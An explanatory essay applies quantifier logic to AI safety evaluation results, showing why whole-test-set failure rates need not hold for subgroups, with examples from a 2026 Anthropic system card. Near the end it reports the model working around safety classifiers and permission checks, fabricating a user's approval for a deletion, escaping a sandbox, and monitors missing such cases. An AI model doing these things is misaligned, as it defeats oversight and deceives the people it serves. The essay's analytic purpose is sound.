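# What an AI safety result for a whole test set says about its parts

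## What evaluation reports claim and what readers infer

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model responds to requests that it should refuse or handle with care. Evaluators assemble a finite set of prompts (messages that a user might send), called the test set, and send each one to the model. A grader, either a person or another AI model, marks each response as acceptable or unsafe. A response marked unsafe is a failure, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of responses graded. If evaluators send 400 prompts once each and the grader marks 8 responses as unsafe, the failure rate is 2%.

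AI developers publish results like this when they release a model, often as a single percentage for the whole test set. Readers usually care about something narrower. A clinic in Seoul wants to know how the model behaves in Korean, and a school wants to know what happens when a pupil mentions self-harm. They have only the overall number, so they apply it to their own case. Whether that is justified depends on exactly what the number describes.

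A subset is any selection of prompts from the test set. A subgroup is a subset whose prompts share a feature, such as a language or a topic. Its share (w) is the fraction of the test set's prompts that belong to it.

### The parts of a claim

Logicians and linguists divide a sentence like "At most 5% of the prompts produced a harmful answer" into three parts. "At most 5% of" is the quantifier, which relates two sets. "The prompts" is the restrictor, the set that the claim is about. "Produced a harmful answer" is the scope, the property ascribed to some portion of that set.

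Write A for the set of prompts, B for the set of things that produced a harmful answer, and |A ∩ B| for the number of members they have in common. Then:

- "At most 5% of the prompts produced a harmful answer" is true when |A ∩ B| ≤ 0.05 × |A|.
- "At most 20 prompts produced a harmful answer" is true when |A ∩ B| ≤ 20.
- "No prompt produced a harmful answer" is true when |A ∩ B| = 0.

Only the percentage claim depends on the size of A. This matters because A is smaller for part of the test set than for the whole set.

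The share of failures that came from Hindi prompts is different from the share of Hindi prompts that failed. "At most 5% of the failures came from Hindi prompts" can be true even if every Hindi prompt failed. For example, if a test set had 40 Hindi prompts and all of them failed, they would account for only 4% of 1,000 total failures.

A reader who applies an overall result to Hindi narrows "the prompts" to "the Hindi prompts" and leaves the rest of the claim unchanged. The narrower claim follows from the original if the quantifier is "no", but not if it is "at most 5% of".

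### A real test, from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, contains a result of exactly this type. Anthropic is the US company that develops the Claude models, and a system card is the long document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single underlying model with different safeguards around it. (Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on November 9, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures below describe the model of September.)

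In the single-turn harmful-request test, Anthropic sent the model isolated requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The published score, called the harmless response rate, is the share of prompts for which the model's response did not help with the requested harm. Subtracting it from 100% gives the failure rate.

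| Model and setting | Harmless response rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API without a system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 5.33% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 0.47% |
| Opus 5, API without a system prompt | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 3.66% |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 1.46% |

The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts to the model. Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat product, where a system prompt comes before whatever the user types. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that includes safety instructions. The ± figures are margins of error.

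Going by the central figures, the claim "at most 5% of the prompts produced a harmful answer" is false for Fable 5.1 on the API and true for it on claude.ai. The claim therefore depends on the setting and the grading, even when it mentions neither. Anthropic describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and it ran the test without the safeguards it adds in production, such as real-time probes. In one scenario, the model declined to give the injection dose the user had asked for, then described how to make an injection safer. The evaluation counted such responses as failures because of their procedural detail, even though many discouraged drug use. So a failure rate of 5.33% measures how often strict grading flagged a response, not how often users of the finished product come to harm.

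The grading and the prompts also change over time. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a score of 98.51% on claude.ai for an older model, Fable 5. The September score for the same model on a test of the same name is 99.54%, so its reported failure rate fell from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine evaluation updates.

Anthropic only partly reports how the failures were spread across the 16 areas. On the API, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 1.67 percentage points below that of Opus 5, the company's previous release. Anthropic traces most of the gap to one area, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. What looks like a small general decline could therefore be a large decline in one area. "Most" of 1.67 points means more than 0.83 points. If the 16 areas had equal numbers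 of prompts, each would make up 6.25% of the test set, and one area could add 0.83 points to the overall failure rate only if Fable 5.1's failure rate in that area were about 13 points higher than Opus 5's (0.83 ÷ 0.0625 ≈ 13.3). The areas may well differ in size, so the 13 points are an illustration and not an estimate.

Anthropic also ran separate tests on single topics. On the API, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) for child safety, 99.30% for suicide and self-harm, and 95.69% for disordered eating. On election integrity it scored 99.67% over 300 prompts, which corresponds to one failure. The failure rate for disordered eating (4.31%) is about 43 times that for child safety (0.10%). Because these tests are separate, their scores aren't a breakdown of the main test's 94.67%. For the main test, Anthropic publishes neither the number of prompts nor a table of results by area or language.

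Even a score for one topic applies only to the test format that produced it. When Anthropic had a simulated user steer the model over several turns, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of child-safety conversations on the API. A school that read only the 99.90% figure would not know this.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting tool and applies it to public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard test sets). The paper observes that reports typically give only a model, a benchmark name and a score, although almost every benchmark in use has internal structure, and safety suites in particular have risk categories. Omitting this structure removes the detail needed to defend a claim. The paper proposes attaching every score to a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to the particular split and scoring rule. A score of 0.994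 for GPT-5 "on MATH" would then be reported as accuracy on the advanced-math portion of one 500-problem version of that benchmark.

Careful readers look at the parts when they can. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged single-turn safety a little worse than before but "basically fine". For the multi-turn tests, where Anthropic charts each area separately, he singled out a fall from 96% to 73% in tracking and surveillance. He had no such chart for the single-turn test, and his verdict covers that test as a whole.

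### Three inferences

Suppose a drug counsellor in Delhi reads the 99.53% for claude.ai and concludes that a client who asks in Hindi about injecting an illegal drug will get a harmless answer. That conclusion depends on three inferences, and each can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The counsellor has moved from the whole test set to one part of it, the Hindi prompts about illegal substances. There is no need to predict the failures in this part, because the model's responses have already been graded and anyone with the full list of results could count them. Anthropic has published the total but not the list, so readers can only use logic and arithmetic to deduce what the total implies about the part. Sixteen areas and seven languages make 112 combinations, so if the prompts were spread evenly, the counsellor's part would be less than 1% of the test set.

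The client's question is probably not in the test set, in Hindi or any other language, so the counsellor is also inferring from tested prompts to untested ones of the same kind. The full list of results would not be enough to check this inference, because it contains no responses to the new prompts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes between tested and untested questions in *New Report*, a summary of a 2026 publication on evaluation statistics. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of questions like them. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. The central estimates can be similar, but their uncertainty differs, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions were included in the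 benchmark. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

That definition depends heavily on what counts as "similar." A prompt that a policy specialist writes to probe for violations may differ from what a frightened client types, and no formula for uncertainty corrects for that difference.

Finally, the counsellor has moved from a set to one prompt. The 0.47% rate describes many responses together, while a single graded response either is a failure or isn't. A single prompt does have its own failure rate, the fraction of responses to it that would fail if someone sent it many times, but this may be far from the rate for the set. For example, Anthropic's test of malicious requests to its coding agent used 61 prompts and ran each one 10 times, which makes 610 responses. If 61 of these had been failures, the failure rate for the set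 would have been 10%. Every prompt could have failed once, or six prompts could have failed all ten times, a seventh once and the other 54 never. Someone interested in one particular prompt would want to know which of these happened, and the 10% rate would be the same either way.

In NIST's tests of reasoning, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, but their chances of answering a given question correctly differed between the tasks. One task consisted of word problems about small tables, and the other asked whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less across repeated tries at the same question, and more from one question to another, than they did on the validity task.

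Anthropic's June 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that the safeguards on Fable 5, an earlier model, trigger on average in less than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI then put its own questions to the model and reported that it refused nearly 100% of those about biology and cybersecurity. The two figures are compatible because the first covers all users' sessions, while the second covers benchmark questions in the two fields that Anthropic's safeguards targeted. A biologist who took "less than 5%" as a forecast for a working day with the model would have made the first two of the counsellor's steps. That biologist could have been badly mistaken, even though the figure may have been accurate for sessions in general.

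### A small invented test set

Real reports rarely include enough detail to check an inference about part of a test set, so this section uses a hypothetical example in which every count is known. The test set has 1,000 prompts, each sent once. The grader marks 20 responses as failures, and 15 of them are responses to the 50 prompts in one subgroup, such as prompts in the same language or on the same topic.

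| | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subgroup | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All other prompts | 950 | 5 | 0.53% |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The subgroup's share is w = 50/1,000 = 0.05. The overall failure rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by share: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.53% ≈ 2%. Because the subgroup is small, its 30% failure rate adds only 1.5 percentage points to the total.

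An evaluator could truthfully report that at most 5% of these prompts produced a harmful answer, or that the model responded harmlessly 98% of the time. Someone whose prompts all belong to the subgroup would see a failure rate of 30%, which is 15 times the overall rate of 2%. For everyone else, the overall rate would overstate the failure rate by a factor of almost four.

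## Which quantified claims hold of every subset

In the invented test set, "at most 5% of the prompts produced a harmful answer" is true of the full set of 1,000 prompts but false of the subgroup of 50. If the grader had found no failures, "no prompt produced a harmful answer" would have been true of the full set and every subset, and readers could have inferred this without seeing the individual results. Linguists and logicians have worked out which quantifiers, like "no", form claims that must hold of every subset if they hold of the whole set, and which, like "at most 5% of", do not.

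Their framework is generalized quantifier theory, which logicians developed from the 1950s on without connecting it to natural language. Westerståhl recounts in *Generalized Quantifiers* that serious work on natural language began in the 1980s, when Jon Barwise, Robin Cooper and a few others noticed that generalized quantifiers were natural meanings for words such as "most" and "no".

### Quantifiers as relations between two sets

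Q(A, B) means that the quantifier Q holds between the restrictor A and the scope B, much as "older than" holds between two people. Here A is a set of prompts, and evaluators send each prompt once, so it either fails or passes. B is usually the set of prompts that fail, though for "all" and "most" it is more naturally the set that pass. A − B is the set of prompts in A that are not in B.

- all(A, B): A ⊆ B, meaning that every member of A is in B
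- no(A, B): |A ∩ B| = 0
- some(A, B): |A ∩ B| ≥ 1
- at most n(A, B): |A ∩ B| ≤ n
- exactly n(A, B): |A ∩ B| = n
- most(A, B): |A ∩ B| > |A − B|
- at most p%(A, B): |A ∩ B| ≤ (p/100) × |A|

These definitions don't depend on the subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) illustrates this with cats, electrons and natural numbers. In each case, "all" means that one set is included in another. Whatever logicians prove about "no" or "at most 5%" therefore also holds for prompts, regardless of any facts about language models.

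Quantifiers of this sort are also what linguists call conservative, which means that Q(A, B) is true exactly when Q(A, A ∩ B) is true. "Most students smoke" amounts to "most students are students who smoke". In a test set, failures outside A therefore make no difference. Whether at most 5% of the Hindi prompts failed doesn't depend on how many Korean prompts failed. "Only" is not conservative, because "only Hindi prompts failed" is false if even one Korean prompt failed. This is one of Westerståhl's reasons for not counting "only" as a determiner, a word such as "every" or "most" that combines with a noun to form a noun phrase.

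The quantifiers on the list also depend only on how many prompts failed, not on which ones. Each claim about failures therefore depends only on the number of failures, f, and the number of passes, g. For the invented test set, f = 20 and g = 980. "No prompt failed" means f = 0, and "at most 20 prompts failed" means f ≤ 20. "At most 5% of the prompts failed" means f ≤ 0.05 × (f + g), which rearranges to g ≥ 19f, or at least 19 passes for every failure.

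A subset can't have more failures or more passes than the whole set. If a claim only limits the number of failures and holds of the whole set, it therefore holds of every subset. The claim that at most 5% of cases fail also requires enough passes, and a subset can have too few. With 15 failures, the subgroup would need at least 285 passes to meet the 5% limit, but it has 35.

The general term for this kind of behavior is monotonicity, and a quantifier can have it in either position:

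- Q is **left decreasing** if, whenever Q(A, B) is true, Q(A′, B) is true for every subset A′ of A.
- Q is **left increasing** if, whenever Q(A, B) is true, Q(A′, B) is true for every set A′ that contains A.
- Q is **right decreasing** or **right increasing** if the same holds when B shrinks or grows and A stays fixed.

Applying an overall result to one language means replacing A with a subset of A, so the inference is valid for every test set only if the quantifier is left decreasing.

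### Narrowing the prompts

Three quantifiers on the list are left decreasing, and each proof takes a line. Let A′ be any subset of A.

- **No:** every failure in A′ is also a failure in A, so if A has none, A′ has none.
- **At most n:** for the same reason A′ has no more failures than A, and A has at most n.
- **All:** if every member of A′ is in A and every member of A is in B, then every member of A′ is in B.

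The other four are not left decreasing, and one counterexample is enough to show this for each. The subgroup is a counterexample to "at most 5%", because 30% of its prompts failed, and to "exactly 20 prompts failed", because only 15 of its prompts did. But "exactly 20" combines "at least 20" with "at most 20", and "at most 20" is left decreasing, so someone who knows the exact count can still conclude that no subset has more than 20 failures.

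"Most prompts received a harmless answer" is true of the subgroup as a whole, where 35 prompts passed and 15 failed, but false of the subset made up of those 15 failures and any 10 of the passes. "Some prompts produced a harmful answer" is false of the 980 prompts that passed. "Some" is left increasing, so a failure in any part of the test set makes the claim true of the whole set.

Reporting passes instead of failures doesn't make a claim hold of every subset. "At least 95% of the prompts received a harmless answer" is true of exactly the same sets as "at most 5% of the prompts failed", so a harmless response rate like the ones Anthropic publishes is no safer to apply to the prompts in one language than a failure rate.

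Stating the proportion differently would not help either. Suppose a claim depends only on the failure rate, is true at 2%, and is left decreasing, meaning that whenever it is true of a set, it is true of every subset. It is then true of a set of 100,000 prompts with 2,000 failures. That set has a subset of 1,000 prompts with 300 failures, so the claim is also true at 30%. Another subset of 1,000 prompts has 900 failures, so the claim is true at 90%. A large enough set with a 2% failure rate has subsets with every possible rate, so the claim would be true of every test set and therefore uninformative. The same argument works from any starting rate strictly between 0% and 100%.

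Formal logic has a similar distinction. Westerståhl proved in 1989 that, over finite sets, every quantifier of this general kind that is left increasing or left decreasing can be defined in first-order logic, the standard logic built from "every" and "there is". Barwise and Cooper had already proved that "most" and "more than half" cannot be defined in first-order logic, a result recounted in *The left-CONS2 Constraint* (Bayırlı, 2022).

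A rate bound still holds after some changes to the set. Westerståhl distinguishes changes to A inside B from changes to A outside B. If A is the set of prompts and B is the set of failures, "at most 5% failed" stays true when evaluators remove prompts that failed or add prompts that passed, but it can become false when they remove prompts that passed. An evaluator who started with only the subgroup's 50 prompts, 15 of which failed, could lower the failure rate from 30% to 5% (15/300) by adding 250 prompts that the model passes, even though the model would still fail the same 15.

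Even with a safe quantifier, a number that describes the whole set can block the inference to a subset. Zwarts (1998), in *Three Types of Polarity*, points out that "none of the six artists was fined" doesn't imply that none of the six deaf artists was fined, because there may not be six deaf artists. Similarly, "none of the 1,000 prompts failed" doesn't imply "none of the 1,000 Hindi prompts failed". Dropping the number from the conclusion gives "no Hindi prompt failed", which does follow.

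### From parts to the whole

Evaluators sometimes have results for several parts and want to make a claim about all of them together. Zwarts uses a property called anti-additivity, which covers inferences from the whole to its parts and from the parts to the whole. A quantifier Q is left anti-additive if Q(A₁ ∪ A₂, B) is true exactly when Q(A₁, B) and Q(A₂, B) are both true, where A₁ ∪ A₂ contains everything in either set. His example is "every goat or donkey will be killed", which is true exactly when every goat and every donkey will be killed.

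Left decreasing quantifiers allow the inference from a union to its parts. They don't necessarily allow the reverse inference, from the parts to the union, but "no" and "all" do. "No" allows it because any failure in the union must be in at least one of the parts. "All" allows it because if A₁ and A₂ both lie inside B, so does their union. This holds for any number of parts, whether or not they overlap.

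Hardly any other quantifiers are left anti-additive. Linglib's *Generalized Quantifiers*, part of a library of linguistic theory for the proof checker Lean, cites a theorem by Stanley Peters and Dag Westerståhl about quantifiers that are conservative, depend only on numbers and ignore everything outside the two sets. Among these, the only nontrivial left anti-additive ones are "every", "no" and a quantifier that is true only when A is empty.

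For finite sets the reason is simple. A finite set is the union of its single members, so a left anti-additive claim is true of a non-empty set exactly when it is true of each prompt taken alone. A single prompt either passes or fails, which leaves four possibilities:

- If the claim is true of a passing prompt and false of a failing one, it is "no prompt failed".
- If it is true of a failing prompt and false of a passing one, it is "all prompts failed".
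- If it is true of both, it is true of every set.
- If it is true of neither, it is false of every non-empty set.

This reasoning assumes that each prompt passes or fails by itself. Ben-Avi and Winter, in *Monotonicity and Collective Quantification*, show that it can fail when a predicate describes a group. If all the students drank a whole glass of beer together, it doesn't follow that all the rich students did, since it may have taken the entire group to finish the glass. Harm can be collective too. Suppose a user could assemble a weapon recipe from one Hindi answer and one English answer. The Hindi answers alone might not add up to a recipe, and neither might the English answers alone, even though the combined answers do. A grader who marks each response separately would not detect this.

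If "at most n prompts failed" is true of a set, it is true of every subset. It can be true of two subsets and false of their union, though, because the failures add up. "At most 15 prompts failed" is true of the subgroup (15 failures) and of the other 950 prompts (5 failures), but the whole set has 20. Adding the subsets' bounds gives a bound that does hold for the union. If each of seven languages has at most 3 failures, the seven together have at most 21.

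A claim that "at most p%" of prompts failed can be true of a whole test set without being true of every part. But if it is true of every part, and each prompt belongs to exactly one part, it is also true of the whole. The overall failure rate is then the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their shares of the prompts, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, if each prompt belongs to exactly one of 16 policy areas, and at most 5% of the prompts in each area failed, then at most 5% failed overall.

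When two parts overlap, the failure rate in their union can be higher than in either part, even with only three prompts. Suppose that prompts a and c fail and prompt b passes. The failure rate is 50% in both {a, b} and {b, c}, but it is 67% in {a, b, c}. The pass on prompt b lowers the rate in both parts but counts only once in the union.

Groups often overlap in practice, because a prompt can be both in Hindi and about illegal drugs. A test set might have 100 Hindi prompts and 100 drug prompts, with 95 prompts in both groups. If those 95 pass and the other 5 in each group fail, each group has a failure rate of 5%, but the two groups combined have 10 failures in 105 prompts, or 9.5%.

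The table shows how each claim behaves, taking n to be at least 1 and p to be above 0 and below 100.

| Claim | If true of a set, true of every subset? | If true of two disjoint parts, true of their union? | If true of two overlapping parts, true of their union? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most n | Yes | No | No |
| At most p% | No | Yes | No |
| Most | No | Yes | No |
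| Exactly n | No | No | No |
| Some | No | Yes | Yes |

"No" and "all" are left anti-additive, and "at most n" is left decreasing but not left anti-additive. The other quantifiers in the table are not left decreasing. The table omits "few" because it can mean either a small number or a small proportion.

### A rate bound on every subset

Guaranteeing that at most 5% of the prompts failed in every non-empty subset of the test set is equivalent to guaranteeing that none failed at all. The same is true with 50% or 99% in place of 5%. A cautious buyer might ask for this stronger guarantee so that it wouldn't matter which part of the test set turned out to be relevant.

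For any percentage p below 100, a guarantee that every non-empty subset of a test set has a failure rate of at most p% holds only if the whole set has no failures. This is because any prompt that causes a failure forms a subset with one member, whose failure rate is 100%. If there are no failures, every non-empty subset has a failure rate of 0%, so the guarantee holds.

A buyer who can tolerate some failures therefore has to specify which subsets matter. "At most 5% in each of the 16 policy areas" is a demanding but achievable standard. It is stronger than "at most 5% overall", because a limit on the failure rate that holds in each of several disjoint parts also holds for those parts combined. "At most 5% in each of the 112 combinations of area and language" is stronger again, since it implies the same limit for every area and every language. Dividing the test set more finely keeps strengthening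 the requirement, until each part is a single prompt and no failures are allowed.

Bayırlı's work on determiners suggests testing a claim on another subset, the failures alone. He proposes that if a claim made with a natural-language determiner is true of A and B, it is also true of A ∩ B and B, a constraint he calls left-CONS2. When B is the set of failures, A ∩ B is the set of prompts in A that failed. In the invented test set, "At most 20 prompts failed" is still true of this subset, because there are only 20 failures. "At most 5% of the prompts failed" is false of it, because every prompt in it failed. Whenever there is at least one failure, the failures form a subset with a 100% failure rate, which breaks any lower rate bound.

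Every left decreasing quantifier satisfies the constraint, since A ∩ B is a subset of A, but not every quantifier that satisfies the constraint is left decreasing. For example, if "most prompts received a harmless answer" is true, it stays true when only the prompts with a harmless answer are kept, but "most" is not left decreasing. The constraint tests only the subset A ∩ B, which is the worst possible subset for an upper bound on failures and a very favorable one for "most".

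Bayırlı recognizes that "at most 70%", "fewer than one third" and the proportional sense of "few" look like exceptions to his proposal, but he argues that they are not single determiners. He analyzes "at most" as a comparison between sets of degrees, which satisfies the constraint. His treatment of "fewer than 70%" requires interpreting a negation in two places, an assumption that he says has had little independent support. Whether his analysis is right makes no difference to a reader of an evaluation report, because either way "at most 70% of the students came" is true when 70% or fewer came, and it can still be false of a subset of the students.

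### Subsets with no prompts in them

The empty set is a subset of every set, so a left decreasing claim must also be true of it. If A is empty, it contains no failures, which makes "no" and "at most n" true. "All" is true too, because A has no member outside B. Logicians call such claims vacuously true. This convention is modern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle took "all A are B" to imply that some As exist.

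For an empty subset, the formula for "at most 5% failures" becomes 0 ≤ 0.05 × 0, which is true, but the failure rate itself is 0/0, which is undefined. The guarantee in the previous argument was therefore limited to non-empty subsets.

Vacuous truth can mislead readers of real reports. Anthropic's September test did not include Swahili, so it is true that no Swahili prompt in the test produced a harmful answer, and also true, in the modern logical sense, that every Swahili prompt in the test did. Linglib includes the general result that "every" and "no" can both hold only if the restrictor (here, the set of Swahili prompts in the test) is empty.

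In ordinary English, "none of the Swahili prompts failed" suggests that the test set contained Swahili prompts. Zwarts doesn't count "none of the" as left decreasing, presumably for this reason. Anyone who infers from a test set with no failures that a subgroup had none should check how many prompts the subgroup contains, because the inference is valid even if it contains zero.

### Narrowing what counts as a failure

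Readers also narrow B while keeping A fixed, for example when they go from "no harmful answers" to "no seriously harmful answers". This is valid because "no" is right decreasing. Every seriously harmful answer is harmful, so if no answers are harmful, none are seriously harmful.

Upper bounds on failure rates are also right decreasing, meaning that they still hold when failure is defined more narrowly. A narrower definition can't increase the number of failures, and it doesn't change the number of prompts. If at most 5% of the prompts produced a harmful answer, at most 5% produced a seriously harmful one. The same bound may not hold for a subset of the prompts.

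A clinic might accept the answers about safer injection that Anthropic's strict grading counted as failures. If every response the clinic counts as a failure also fails by Anthropic's standard, the clinic's failure rate on the same responses can't be higher than the rate Anthropic reported. If the clinic's standards are stricter than Anthropic's, the reported rate isn't an upper limit.

Claims about good behavior often use "all" or "most", which are instead right increasing. "All the prompts received a harmless answer" therefore implies that all of them received an answer that was harmless or legal, but not that all of them received one that was harmless and accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy marks these patterns with a sign to the left of the word for the restrictor and one to the right for the scope. "Every" is written −every+, "no" is −no−, and "most" is ·most+, where the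 dot means that the word is neither increasing nor decreasing on that side. In this notation "at most 5%" would have a dot on the left and a minus on the right.

When each of several kinds of failure has a rate of zero, the rate for all of them combined is also zero, but a percentage limit that holds for each kind may not hold for the combination. If no prompt produced a hateful answer and none produced a violent one, then none produced an answer that was hateful or violent. If at most 5% of prompts produced a hateful answer and at most 5% a violent one, as many as 10% may have produced one or the other.

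The difference between narrowing A and narrowing B is easy to miss when the same word can go in either place. Suppose the subgroup in the invented test set is the Hindi prompts. Because "at most 5%" is right decreasing, the overall result implies that at most 5% of all 1,000 prompts were Hindi prompts that failed. That is true, since there were 15 of them, or 1.5%, but the claim that at most 5% of the Hindi prompts failed is false.

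A claim with "no" or "at most n" means the same whether "Hindi" is applied to the failures or to the prompts. "At most 20 prompts were Hindi prompts that failed" and "at most 20 Hindi prompts failed" both depend only on the number of Hindi failures. Linguists call such quantifiers symmetric or intersective, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "at most one-third of the" among those that lack this property. With a percentage, moving "Hindi" from the failures to the prompts changes the denominator from 1,000 to 50, so the 1.5% becomes 30%.

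## How "few", "rarely" and "no evidence of" change the inference

Evaluation reports often describe results with words such as "few" and "rarely" instead of figures. These words can refer to either a count or a rate. An upper limit on the count for the whole test set also holds for every subset, but an upper limit on the rate may not.

### Two senses of "few"

The linguist Barbara Partee argued in 1989 that "few" is ambiguous. *Reverse proportionality without context dependent standards* (Bale and Schwarz, 2018) presents her case with two of her test sentences, "There were few faculty children at the 1980 picnic" and "Few egg-laying mammals suckle their young". The picnic sentence uses the cardinal sense of "few", which concerns a number. It can be true even if every faculty child came, because the faculty may have had only a handful of children. The mammal sentence uses the proportional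 sense, which here concerns the fraction of egg-laying mammals that suckle their young.

With A as the restrictor and B as the scope, the definitions are:

- cardinal few(A, B): |A ∩ B| < n, where n is a small number
- proportional few(A, B): |A ∩ B| / |A| < p, where p is a small fraction

"Few" can work like "at most n" (the cardinal sense) or "at most p%" (the proportional sense). If few prompts in a test set failed in the cardinal sense, the same is true of every subset, but this doesn't follow in the proportional sense. In the invented test set, 20 of 1,000 prompts failed, including 15 of the 50 prompts in one subgroup. If n is 25 and p is 5, "few prompts failed" is true of the whole set in both senses. It is true of the subgroup only in the cardinal sense, because 15 is less than 25 but 30% is more than 5%.

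The cardinal inference is valid, but it may not tell the reader much. If fewer than 25 of 50 prompts fail, the failure rate could still be as high as 48%. If a test set has only four Swahili prompts, all four could fail and "few Swahili prompts failed" would still be true in the cardinal sense. In the proportional sense, "few" can never amount to "all", and Partee used this difference to tell the two senses apart, as Bayırlı recounts. "Perhaps because there are few" makes sense after a report that few egg-laying mammals turned up in a survey, but sounds wrong after the claim that few egg-laying mammals suckle their young.

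"Few cooks applied" can also mean that cooks made up a small share of the applicants. Likewise, "few Hindi prompts failed" can mean that Hindi prompts made up a small share of the failures. If they did, so did any subset of them, but this puts no limit on the Hindi failure rate.

Comparisons can also be ambiguous between counts and rates. Bale and Schwarz point out that "More cooks applied to our program than to yours" can be true because cooks were 20% of one program's applicants and 10% of the other's, regardless of how many cooks applied to each. Suppose that 15 of 50 Hindi prompts and 20 of 500 English prompts failed. "There were more failures in Hindi than in English" is false if it compares counts and true if it compares rates (30% against 4%).

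### When the threshold moves

Cardinal "few" passes from a set to its subsets only if n stays the same, and in conversation n often changes. Bale and Schwarz, crediting Westerståhl, describe how a speaker can get the proportional sense from the cardinal one by setting n in proportion to the size of the set. If n is always 5% of the prompts under discussion, it is 50 for the whole test set and 2.5 for the subgroup. Twenty failures in the whole set then count as few, but if 15 of them are in the subgroup, those 15 are not few for the subgroup. An evaluator who says that few prompts failed, but denies that few of the subgroup's prompts failed, hasn't contradicted herself, because she used a different n in each statement.

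The threshold can even change within a sentence. In Partee's example "Many boys date many girls", the number of boys must be much larger to count as "many" than the number of girls each boy dates.

Penka's *One many, many readings* derives the threshold for "many" from a comparison class set by context. The number of students who took an introductory course may be large compared with other courses, or with the same course in earlier years. For a safety test, the comparison might be with earlier models. A model's 20 failures on the whole test set are few if earlier models had 80, but if 15 of them are in one language where earlier models had two, the failures in that language are not few.

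A number can also be neither few nor many. Bayırlı imagines a 100-question exam with a class average of around 40%. Students with fewer than 20 correct answers got few right, students with more than 60 got many right, and everyone in between got neither few nor many right. A safety report that avoids the word "few" therefore doesn't imply many failures.

### Rates in the Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic wrote in the summary of its September system card that the model "rarely over-refused" benign requests on sensitive topics. Over-refusal means declining a request that is appropriate to answer. "Rarely" is an adverb, but the same analysis applies to it. Following the philosopher David Lewis, Partee (1990) explains in *Domains of Quantification and Semantic Typology* that adverbs of this kind quantify over cases. For example, "A quadratic equation usually has two different solutions" means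 that most quadratic equations have two different solutions. In Anthropic's sentence, the restrictor is the benign requests in the test and the scope is "the model refused".

"Rarely" covers both of the model's refusal rates on benign prompts, which were 0% on the API and 0.34% (± 0.06%) on claude.ai. If the 0% is exact and not rounded, the model refused no benign prompt on the API in any language or policy area. The 0.34% is a rate for the whole set, so the rate for a subset such as Korean prompts could be much higher.

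"Rarely over-refused" also applies only to the conditions of the test, which Anthropic ran without its production safeguards. In the same summary, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and responses, would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. A security engineer could run into these blocks regularly without making "rarely over-refused" false.

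Anthropic also monitored the model's internal use, including evaluation transcripts. It caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off, in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (a completion is one output from the model). Here "fewer than" limits the percentage of monitored completions, though the phrase often introduces a count. A million monitored completions could include up to 99 such cases, and all of them could come from one team or one type of task.

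The cases are probably concentrated in part of the test set, because the model can only work around a check that gets in its way. In one case, a malfunctioning security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands, and the model rewrote a command so that the check wouldn't recognize it. In another, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Completions in which no check blocked the model lower the overall rate, even though they gave it nothing to work around. A company whose permission checks often block the model would want to know the rate among completions where a check blocked it, and that rate could be far above 0.01%.

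### Claims about a search

Anthropic added that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of several more serious behaviors, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and overtly malicious actions. This claim is again about the monitored completions, but finding no instances in the whole set means finding none in any subset, such as the coding sessions.

The scope, however, is "the monitoring found sandbagging in it", which is narrower than "sandbagging occurred in it". Assuming no false alarms, every case the monitoring found did occur, so if no sandbagging occurred, the monitoring found none. But finding none doesn't show that none occurred, because the monitoring may have missed some.

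Anthropic's card describes a case that was missed at first. An outside partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the model away from other files. In one of thousands of trials, the model exploited a vulnerability and retrieved files from outside. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation. Before that search, the partner could truthfully have said that it had found no instance of Fable 5 doing this, but it would have been wrong to say that Fable 5 never did. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed.

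A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence about a subgroup where the search works poorly. Suppose English and Hindi each have 10 real cases, and a monitor has a 90% chance of catching each English case and a 10% chance of catching each Hindi case, independently of the others. The chance that it finds none is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, in English and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in Hindi. Finding nothing would therefore almost rule out 10 cases in English, but the monitor could easily miss 10 cases in Hindi.

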